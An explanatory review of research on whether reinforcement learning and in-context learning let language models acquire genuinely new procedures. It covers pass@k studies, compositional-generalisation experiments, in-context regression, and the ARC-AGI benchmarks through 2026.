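### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. If training added new procedures, they reasoned, the trained model should solve problems that its base model cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

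pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A made-up test with two problems shows how a model can get better and worse at the same time:

| | Easy problem, per attempt | Hard problem, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each model had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while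 the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

On a set of contest problems, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the model trained with reinforcement learning solved. It gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what the trained model can do. A model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k), so the test can detect a gain.

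### Objections to the comparison

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that base models often do, whereas trained models still scored well when a second model also checked their reasoning. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this by reading the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. So lucky guesses inflate the base models' scores but don't explain the whole result.

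The statistics are a bigger problem. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) re-tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues used. Only one trained model clearly beat its base model with few attempts and lost to it with many, and that result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Limits on answer length also distort the comparison, because unfinished answers count as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

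Yang gave four trained models 32,000 tokens per answer on 1,060 new contest problems. The two smaller models fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but the two larger ones showed no detectable loss. In Yang's own training runs, all four models trained with GRPO fell behind after about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

One small base model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The model improved on hard problems on average, and these losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

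A crossover therefore shows that the model lost some solutions during training, though it may have gained others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number were no longer solved. When only the hardest problems contributed to the updates, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found more losses than gains across the models they examined.

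### Training for longer

Another objection is that the training was too short. In ProRL (2025), Liu and others trained a small model for much longer and reported that it could then solve problems beyond its base model's reach. The evidence came from tasks on which the base model did badly, in particular two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers an explanation: early training strengthens answers that are already likely, and exploration of rarer ones comes later. (Four of ProRL's authors also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, so the two camps overlap.)

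More training steps eventually bring little improvement. According to *BroRL* (2025), ProRL's average mathematics score was 61.69 after 3,000 steps and reached only 62.02 with further training. Training with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16 raised it to 62.85, also a small gain.

Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) presents the most sceptical recent evidence. Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from and divided each improvement into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, minus the problems lost in the same way, never exceeded 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, about five held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. For a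 later version of ProRL, the whole gain on physics at the token limit used in training came from finishing within that limit.

These models had learned from long worked solutions before reinforcement learning began, so they may have had less to gain from it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, while the same training after fine-tuning on solutions raised only pass@1. Ordinary benchmarks also mix many skills, most of which the base model has, so a single new procedure could easily go unnoticed.

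### A puzzle language the base model could not use

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose a task that the base model never solved. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots, into a small text language. Each robot carries a tape of colours. One kind of part removes the first colour and uses it to decide where the robot goes next. Another adds a colour to the end. The model has to write a factory that accepts only certain tapes.

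Two of the colour-removing parts are enough to accept tapes that contain red followed immediately by blue. The first part sends the robot to the second after red and back to itself after blue. The second accepts the robot after blue and sends it back to itself after red. Each part represents how much of the pattern has appeared. Longer patterns with four colours need many more parts and more careful routing.

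An open model with 4 billion weights was trained on 742 problems like this and tested on 100 others. Before training, it failed all 12,800 attempts at the test problems (128 per problem), so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

Rewarding only perfect programs taught the model nothing. The team then gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a program handled correctly. The partial scores rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, and the model wrote almost no perfect programs. But when the researchers used partial credit as a warm-up and then rewarded only perfect programs, the model learned the task. It still solved less than 1% of the problems for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose sharply. The final model solved all the test problems.

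This is hard to reconcile with the view that the base model sets a practical limit. The language was new, and Sun and colleagues hadn't shown the model any solutions to these problems. But textbooks on text search already explain the underlying idea, which is to keep track of a partial match. The model probably learned to build a familiar kind of procedure from unfamiliar parts, which is well short of inventing the idea.

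### Putting known functions together

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, separated learning the parts of a procedure from learning to combine them. They wrote 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts marks around each letter, so func_15(func_16("aab")) is «a»«b». An open model with 8 billion weights first learned each function on its own, from worked examples. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on pairs of functions from one group, rewarding only the correct final string, and tested it on functions from another group.

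Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both accuracies near zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the pairs also failed, never exceeding 2.6% on chains of three.

On chains of five, the trained model's lead in pass@k also grew with more attempts, from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On easier problems the lead shrank with more attempts, as in the earlier work. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the results supporting scepticism come largely from problems that base models could already solve, where there was little need to develop anything new during training.

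Similar gains appear outside artificial string tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs instead of single problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but that training only on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

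How well a model combines operations also depends on how they are arranged. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to use more numbers than in training and to arrange them in new ways, but still had trouble with lopsided expressions such as a − (b × (c + d)), where each step is nested inside the one before it.

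### Extending, combining and replacing a method

OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, tests three kinds of generalisation separately. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 problems for each test. (Nouha Dziri, first author of the earlier multiplication study, co-wrote this paper and *RL Grokking Recipe*.)

Exploratory generalisation means using a known method on harder cases, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on eight-sided ones. The model's improvement on harder cases varied by task. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training difficulty and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training difficulty and 8 points on harder problems. Other models show a similar limit. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that could solve only two-step mazes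 before training managed about six steps afterwards, but had little success at eight or more.

Compositional generalisation means combining methods practised separately. For instance, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. It didn't improve on this task, and it gained very little on most other combinations. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in the training.

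But a model does not always need to train on combined problems to solve them. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with gravity in some problems and a moving container in others. It then got 60% to 70% right on some combinations it had never practised, up from nearly zero. They suggest that pieces of code can simply be merged, whereas combining two mathematical methods often takes a new idea.

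Transformative generalisation means giving up a familiar method for a different one. In one example, the training problems can be solved by listing cases, such as counting the five-letter words you can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n you can make from three letters with n − 1 copies of each. Listing cases is impractical here, but you can count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

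Reinforcement learning hardly helped with problems that needed a different method from the usual one, and accuracy often stayed at zero. On one type of matrix problem, training lowered accuracy by 30 points from the base model's 70%, apparently because the model relied more on the usual method. The model trained on bouncing-ball problems also stayed near zero on special cases where the motion repeats perfectly. These failures are the most important here because this kind of generalisation is the closest to inventing an algorithm, but both models were small and neither had been trained to switch methods.

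### Conditions for gaining a new procedure

Partial credit helped the Manufactoria model because it gave different scores to programs that were all still wrong. Partial credit suits programming, where a checker can run many tests, better than mathematics, where grading each step takes a lot of work. But on a harder family of factory puzzles called PREPEND, the partial scores rose slightly and then leveled off, and Sun and colleagues never got the model to write a working program.

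Practice on easier problems can replace partial credit if those problems call for a similar method. The researchers tried two kinds of practice puzzles for the original factory task. Puzzles about repeated colour patterns led to near-complete success. The other puzzles were about as difficult but didn't help much. They involved reading the colours as binary digits and deciding whether the number was large enough.

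*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a comparable result for chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Fine-tuning the model first on combined examples raised accuracy to 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61% with half as much training.

The model also needs to have learned the component skills. Yuan and colleagues found that practice at combining string functions raised accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basic Countdown skills. A model without those skills failed completely. In *Select and Improve* (2026), knowing the components was not enough. Models learned to solve longer chains of algebra problems if their earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, and did not improve otherwise. Yuan and colleagues' model had no such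 examples, but it could already solve a few chains before reinforcement learning, which may have provided some correct answers to reward.

Finally, training has to last long enough, and the time needed is hard to know in advance. Anyone who had stopped the Manufactoria run after 400 steps would have concluded that the task was beyond the model. In a large mixed set of problems, each hard type comes up less often, so the wait could be much longer. A lack of improvement in a short experiment is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning cannot produce a procedure.

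## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Unlike reinforcement learning, in-context learning doesn't change a model's weights. If a prompt lists a few French words with their English translations and ends with another French word, the model will usually continue with the right translation. Training can put a learning algorithm into the weights, which the model then runs on the examples in the prompt, so it doesn't need to invent anything. It would be much more surprising if the examples led a model to a learning algorithm that training had not given it.

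### Fitting a linear rule

Translation is a poor test, because the training text is full of French and English. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, instead trained transformers from scratch on prompts made only of numbers:

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_query

Each input x is a list of 20 random numbers. A hidden rule multiplies each number by its own coefficient and adds up the results to give a single number y. Every prompt has new coefficients, and the model has to predict y for the last input.

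The standard solution is least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. If the rows of a table X are the example inputs and y lists their outputs, the estimated coefficients are

ĉ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Suppose each input has two numbers, and the prompt gives y = 5 for (1, 1) and y = −1 for (1, −1). The two coefficients must add up to 5, and the first minus the second must be −1, so they are 2 and 3. For the query (2, 1), the answer is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. If the prompt contained only the first example, many pairs of coefficients would fit. Least squares would then use the smallest coefficients that fit, 2.5 and 2.5, and predict 7.5.

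The trained transformer, which had 9.5 million weights, came close to least squares with any number of examples. On a scale where always answering zero scores an error of about 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. (Least squares makes no error from 20 examples on, because 20 equations determine 20 coefficients.)

Memorised coefficients can't explain this. The model had trained on 32 million sets of them, but even the best set would give an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. A model trained on only 10,000 sets did about as well as the original, although the best of those would give an error of about 0.5. Copying from the most similar examples in the prompt doesn't explain it either. When all the example inputs came from one region and the query from another, the error after 40 examples was still only 0.004.

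The learned procedure only approximates least squares, though. Least squares works at any scale, but the model's error rose to 0.58 when the inputs were three times as large as in training.

Garg and colleagues also trained separate models on harder kinds of rule, including decision trees that apply up to four yes-or-no tests to the input, with each result determining the next test. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard program for learning trees, and 0.31 for XGBoost with simplified inputs. XGBoost is a general tool, while the transformer had been trained on exactly this kind of tree. Still, nobody had given the transformer a method for learning trees, and Garg and colleagues suggest that researchers might extract a new one from the network. If so, the transformer would have learned the algorithm during training, and the prompt would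 only have supplied data for it.

### What the model may be running

One candidate is gradient descent, the method that developers use to train networks in the first place. It starts with a guess for the coefficients and repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. Starting from zero, the prediction after one step is

(η / N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query),

where N is the number of examples, η sets the size of the step, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the two-number case, the dot products with the query (2, 1) are 3 for the first example and 1 for the second. With η = 0.5, the prediction is 0.25 × (5 × 3 − 1 × 1) = 3.5. More steps move it to 5.25, then 6.125, and on towards 7.

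Attention suits this calculation because it compares the query with each earlier input and combines the corresponding outputs in proportion to how closely the inputs match. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that one simplified attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent. The step changes activations rather than weights, and further layers can take further steps.

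They then trained such a layer on random linear rules, and its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, even for inputs at a different scale. Blending the trained weights with the weights from their proof left the error unchanged, which is good evidence that training had found the same solution. Trained models with several layers improved on plain gradient descent by also adjusting the inputs along the way.

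But the layers in this experiment lacked softmax, which standard attention uses to turn the comparisons into positive shares that add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their finding to explain only part of in-context learning, and *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) considers it unclear whether results from such simplified models carry over to standard transformers. Transformers could also use other methods. For a simple version of the task, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that approximates the least-squares formula directly.

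Ridge regression is another candidate. It works like least squares but pulls the coefficients towards zero, which helps when the outputs contain random noise:

ĉ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here σ² measures the amount of noise, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If training draws each coefficient from a standard bell curve around zero, no other method has a lower average error.

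A third possibility is that the model stores the tasks from its training and works out which of them the prompt resembles. If training used M sets of coefficients, c₁ to c_M, equally often, the best such estimate is a Bayesian average:

ĉ = Σ pᵢcᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²).

Eᵢ is task i's total squared error on the examples in the prompt, so tasks that fit the examples well get most of the weight. The sum includes only the M training tasks, so any other task gets no weight, however well it fits the examples.

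Suppose the only training tasks were (2, 2) and (0, 3), and the prompt again comes from the rule (2, 3). The squared errors are 2 and 8. With σ² = 0.25, the average gives (2, 2) more than 100,000 times as much weight as (0, 3), so it predicts 6 instead of 7. More examples would not usually help, because they only shift more weight to whichever stored task is closest.

| Procedure | Coefficients | Prediction for (2, 1) |
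|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2, 3) | 7 |
| One step of gradient descent | (1, 1.5) | 3.5 |
| Three steps of gradient descent | (1.75, 2.625) | 6.125 |
| Ridge regression | about (1.78, 2.67) | about 6.2 |
| Average over stored tasks (2, 2) and (0, 3) | almost exactly (2, 2) | about 6 |

With many examples and little noise, the procedures in the first four rows become hard to tell apart, provided gradient descent runs for enough steps. A good score therefore doesn't show which procedure the model uses, and researchers have to look for cases where their outputs differ.

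In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the transformers' squared error stopped improving at about 10⁻⁵, even when the examples fully determined the answer. Simple gradient descent reaches a squared error nine orders of magnitude smaller. So a transformer that runs something like gradient descent does so only roughly.

### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

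The Bayesian average and ridge regression disagree most about tasks that were missing from training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used this difference to test which of the two a transformer learns. For each model, they drew a fixed set of tasks, ranging from a handful to about a million. They trained an eight-layer transformer on prompts from that set alone, then tested it on new tasks. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with an input of eight numbers and a noisy output.

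When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian average, doing as well as possible on the training tasks but badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to beat the Bayesian average on new tasks, and with enough of them it did about as well as ridge regression.

The researchers found where the change occurs by training models on more prompts per task. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training made models rely more on the tasks they had seen, as expected. Above it, the extra training moved their predictions closer to ridge regression, even though the Bayesian average would have given a lower error on the training data.

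The transformer still did better than the Bayesian average when Raventós and colleagues blurred that average by the amount that worked best on new tasks. This suggests that the model wasn't just remembering a blurred version of the tasks because it couldn't store so many exactly. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, much as it helped Wang and colleagues' models switch to a general method sooner.

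The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the training tasks cover it more thinly. Even so, a model trained on about a million tasks stayed close to ridge regression at all three sizes.

This is strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning only retrieves tasks from training. But the new tasks differed from the training tasks only in their coefficients, which the researchers drew in the same way as before. All the tasks were linear, and their inputs came from the same distribution as in training. In the sorting example, this would be like giving the model new lists to sort rather than a new kind of problem.

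### Tasks outside the training range

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, leaving a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was defined by ten coefficients, which you can picture as a point on the surface of a sphere. The training tasks all lay within a certain angle of one chosen point, and the test tasks could lie anywhere.

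Models trained only on tasks less than about 120 degrees from that point did well only in or near the training region. Models trained on a wider region did about equally well everywhere on the sphere, including the opposite side. A Bayesian average over the training region couldn't do this, because it gives no weight to tasks outside it. The transition happened at about the same angle for models with two, three and ten layers. Similar transitions appeared at other angles when the rule sorted inputs into two classes or was a small neural network.

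This is the strongest evidence for the view that in-context learning can go beyond the tasks in training, but geometry limits how much it shows. In ten dimensions, a region that extends 120 degrees from its centre already covers about 94% of the sphere, and the tasks directly opposite the centre are the central tasks with the sign of every output reversed. The models learned something more general than their training required, but it was still a way of fitting linear rules.

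At about the same time, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) found a clear failure on the same kind of problem. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, they trained models on inputs of 20 numbers, all drawn from a random half of the 20 dimensions. The models did well on new prompts from that half but made large errors on prompts from the other half, although least squares handles both equally well. Restricting the coefficients instead of the inputs had much the same effect.

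Hill and colleagues also found that the network's final activations varied mainly along the same two directions for every familiar prompt, but that these directions changed from one unfamiliar prompt to the next. How closely a prompt matched the familiar pattern predicted how well the model did on it.

The two results are compatible. Goddard and colleagues varied all ten coefficients during training, so every input number affected the answer at some point. In Hill and colleagues' main experiment, the training inputs covered only half the dimensions. Training doesn't adjust how a network processes a direction in which no input points, just as it doesn't adjust the encodings of unused positions in experiments on longer inputs. A general procedure for fitting linear rules would then fail because it receives garbled data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't cover the case with restricted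 coefficients, where the model probably learned to ignore differences that had never affected an output.

Transformers often succeed under milder changes. For example, *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) found that accuracy hardly changed when the mix of tasks differed between training and testing, as long as the test tasks were still smooth curves of the kind used in training. As *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points out, the failure Hill and colleagues found doesn't contradict the theorems that prove in-context learning optimal for other kinds of function, and researchers still disagree about why in-context learning works.

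### Choosing among several procedures

A transformer can choose a method after looking at the examples in its prompt, much as a statistician chooses one after looking at the data. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm selection and proves that it can work in two ways. The network can first check a simple property of the examples, for instance treating the problem as classification if every output is 0 or 1 and fitting a line otherwise. Or it can run several methods side by side on some of the examples, test them on the rest, and use the one with the smallest error.

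In an experiment, the researchers trained one transformer on linear rules with either a little noise or a lot. The two cases need different versions of ridge regression, and the prompt did not label the case. The transformer came close to the lowest possible error on both, which no single version of ridge regression could match. The proofs use hand-set weights, so they show that selection is possible, but not that the trained model selects in either of these two ways.

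In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) found the same ability with rules on strings of bits. One type of rule outputs 1 only if certain bits have certain values, for instance if the second bit is 1 and the sixth is 0. Some prompts began with a teaching sequence, a short set of examples chosen so that only one rule of this type fits them. Others contained only random examples.

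A transformer trained only on random examples couldn't benefit from a teaching sequence and still needed many more examples. One trained only on teaching sequences did badly without them. A third, trained on both kinds of prompt, learned quickly when given a teaching sequence and otherwise did about as well as the model trained on random examples. It had apparently learned two algorithms and used whichever suited the prompt. Each algorithm appeared only in models trained on the kind of prompt it suited.

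### Where in-context learning fails

With 28 bits and 70 random examples, the transformers in that study learned rules of this type perfectly, while copying the answer of the most similar example was right 81% of the time. But they failed to learn parity rules, which output 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1. Even with two relevant bits out of ten, their accuracy after about 140 examples was 54%, close to chance. An ordinary small network trained on the same number of examples of a single rule learned it perfectly.

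Transformers probably have enough capacity for this task, since ten bits contain only 45 pairs and a transformer could in principle test them all in parallel. More likely, training never found the method, because a nearly correct guess about the relevant bits is no better than a random one, which leaves little partial progress to reward. Fitting a linear rule is different, since slightly wrong coefficients give slightly wrong answers. The model had not learned a procedure that could use the examples in the prompt, even though they contained all the information needed. When training included teaching sequences, transformers did learn parity rules with few relevant bits.

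Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested transformers on kinds of function that were missing from their training. They first trained a model on two kinds of linear function, one with 20 non-zero coefficients and the other with two. It did nearly as well on each kind as a model trained on that kind alone, so it needed almost no extra examples to choose between them. But a model trained only on functions with two non-zero coefficients did badly on functions with 20, although both kinds are linear.

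They then trained a model on straight lines and waves. Given points from either, it continued the pattern. When the points came from a line and a wave added together, its predictions made sense only if one of the two dominated. Otherwise they were erratic and didn't fit the examples in the prompt. The model also failed on waves with extremely high or low frequencies, which were inside the support but very rare, making up about 100 of its billion training examples.

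A transformer that Garg and colleagues had trained only on small neural networks could also learn linear rules, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. This seems to point the other way, but a linear rule is a special case of such a network, since two of the network's units can combine to form a straight line. A procedure for learning these networks therefore already works for linear rules, whereas neither a procedure for lines nor one for waves works for their sum.

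### Whether the prompt can create a learning algorithm

None of these experiments shows a new learning algorithm arising in the prompt. Wherever a model succeeded, it could have solved the task with a procedure that its training had directly rewarded, or a modest extension of one. When a task needed a different procedure, as with the sum of a line and a wave, the model failed. Goddard and colleagues come closest to an exception, because their models handled tasks that the best strategy for their training data would have got wrong. But those models had already learned a more general procedure during training.

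These small models were trained on one narrow skill, whereas language models learn from text that nobody arranged as exercises. Bhattamishra and colleagues also looked for learning algorithms in language models. They froze the inner layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained only new input and output layers on a task that required finding the most similar earlier example and copying its answer. The resulting model did the task almost perfectly, while a network of the same size with random inner layers did little better than chance. Pretraining on ordinary text had evidently put at least this simple learning algorithm into GPT-2's weights.

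They also gave GPT-4 and two other language models of 2023 prompts containing bit strings and their outputs, without saying what type of rule produced the outputs. On strings of up to seven bits, all three did at least as well as copying the output of the most similar example. There are 2¹²⁸ possible rules for seven bits, so the models had to learn from the prompt, but a simple method learned in pretraining would be enough to get these scores. GPT-4 did slightly better than copying even with 15 bits.

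All of these tests also required an immediate answer. A person fitting the sum of a line and a wave might guess the line, subtract it, see whether the remainder looks like a wave, and adjust the guess. Yadlowsky and colleagues' model had learned to fit both parts, but it had to predict in a single pass, without being able to write down a trial line and check the remainder. Its failure is therefore good evidence about how a single pass handles unfamiliar functions, but much weaker evidence about a model that can reason in writing.

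## Working out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle

A model that reasons in writing can guess a rule, try it on the examples and guess again. The best-known test of this is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids and has its own rule for turning the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and there are usually two to six examples, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026).

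Here is a very easy made-up puzzle, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
2 0 0    0 0 0     0 4 0    0 0 0     6 0 7
0 3 0 -> 0 0 0     0 5 0 -> 0 4 0     0 0 0 -> ?
0 0 0    2 3 0     1 0 0    1 5 0     6 8 0
```

After the first example, you might think that everything moves to the bottom row. In the second, the 4 comes to rest on top of the 5, so the coloured cells must be falling until something stops them. This Python program solves the puzzle by moving the empty cells in each column to the top:

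```
def solve(grid):
    columns = zip(*grid)
    fallen = [[c for c in col if c == 0] +
              [c for c in col if c != 0] for col in columns]
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*fallen)]
```

For the test grid, it returns an empty top row, then 6 0 0, then 6 8 7.

### Chollet's position

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objects that developers can get a high score on most AI tests by giving a program enough practice or built-in knowledge. A program can become excellent at chess this way without getting any better at learning other games. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it needs. The paper's puzzles assume only what he calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

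In 2023 Chollet described a language model as a store of small programs. In his description, a prompt works like a search query that retrieves one of them, and the model can also interpolate between neighbouring programs to produce some that no document contained. But a puzzle with a really unfamiliar rule needs a new program made for that puzzle alone, and Chollet thought that language models couldn't build one. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with a search through possible programs. The early scores fitted his view. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and the far more capable GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024 when it answered directly.

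That year he called language models a dead end on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as people do. According to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he also said that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years.

Chollet changed his mind about some of this in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better than any earlier model. He called it a genuine breakthrough and guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, each of which acts as a program in ordinary language. He had always asked for a new program for each new task, and reasoning models let him see how a language model might write one. A year later ARC Prize (2025), the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models. Pixel Magazine's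 *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after another jump in performance in September 2026, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his AGI forecast forward.

### Methods that raised the scores

The simplest method is to write many programs and keep those that reproduce the examples. In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o, with its weights fixed, write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and reached 50% on a public set. However, GPT-4o had probably seen some of the public puzzles during training, and Greenblatt's prompts included worked solutions to others. A program can also reproduce the examples and still follow the wrong rule. If the puzzle above had only its first example, a program that moves everything to the bottom row would pass.

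Program search can work without any neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes an evolutionary search guided by pattern detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the benchmark, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. The system has no trained weights, so its score can't come from training on similar puzzles, but people supplied the detectors.

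A model that reasons in a long chain of thought also keeps its weights fixed while it works on a puzzle. The o3 version that ARC Prize tested scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. However, OpenAI had included three quarters of the public training puzzles in the model's training data, so it had practised the format.

Test-time training changes the model's weights. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, by Akyürek and others, which received a 2024 ARC Prize paper award, describes one such method. Given a puzzle with three examples, the method hides the output of one and trains the model to predict it from the other two, then repeats this for each of the others. It expands this tiny dataset by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. Rotating the puzzle above, for example, makes the cells fall sideways, which is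 a different rule but an equally good exercise. After this brief training, the model answers the real test, and the method discards the weight changes before the next puzzle. A model with 8 billion weights, first trained on synthetic puzzles of the same kind, solved 53% of the public evaluation puzzles with this method.

The winning paper that year, by Li and others, relied even more on synthetic puzzles. A language model produced up to 400,000 of them by varying fewer than 200 hand-written ones. The team trained one network to write a program for each puzzle and another to draw the output directly. The two networks solved rather different sets of puzzles, even though they were trained on the same ones.

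### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid pairs with interactive games. ARC Prize (2026) released it on 25 March 2026 with hundreds of turn-based games made by human designers. The games have no instructions, rules or stated goals, so a player has to experiment, discover what counts as winning, and apply what it has learned to harder levels. Chollet (2026) reports that at release, people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

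The score depends on how many actions a player needs. According to the news site The Decoder, the original formula for each level was

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The human figure was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this was too strict, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the best score impossible to reach. ARC Prize now uses the median among players who finished the level.

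The early failures look a lot like what Chollet described in 2023. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 games by two leading models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood how the game worked. They also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Sokoban or Breakout, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, which means they retrieved a familiar game when they needed to work out a new one.

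### The scores up to December 2026

ARC Prize tests models on the games in two ways. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry from one move to the next. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. The figures below come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results*, but the newest standard scores and the 2026 contest figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The GPT-5.2 Pro score is OpenAI's own, as given by IntuitionLabs.

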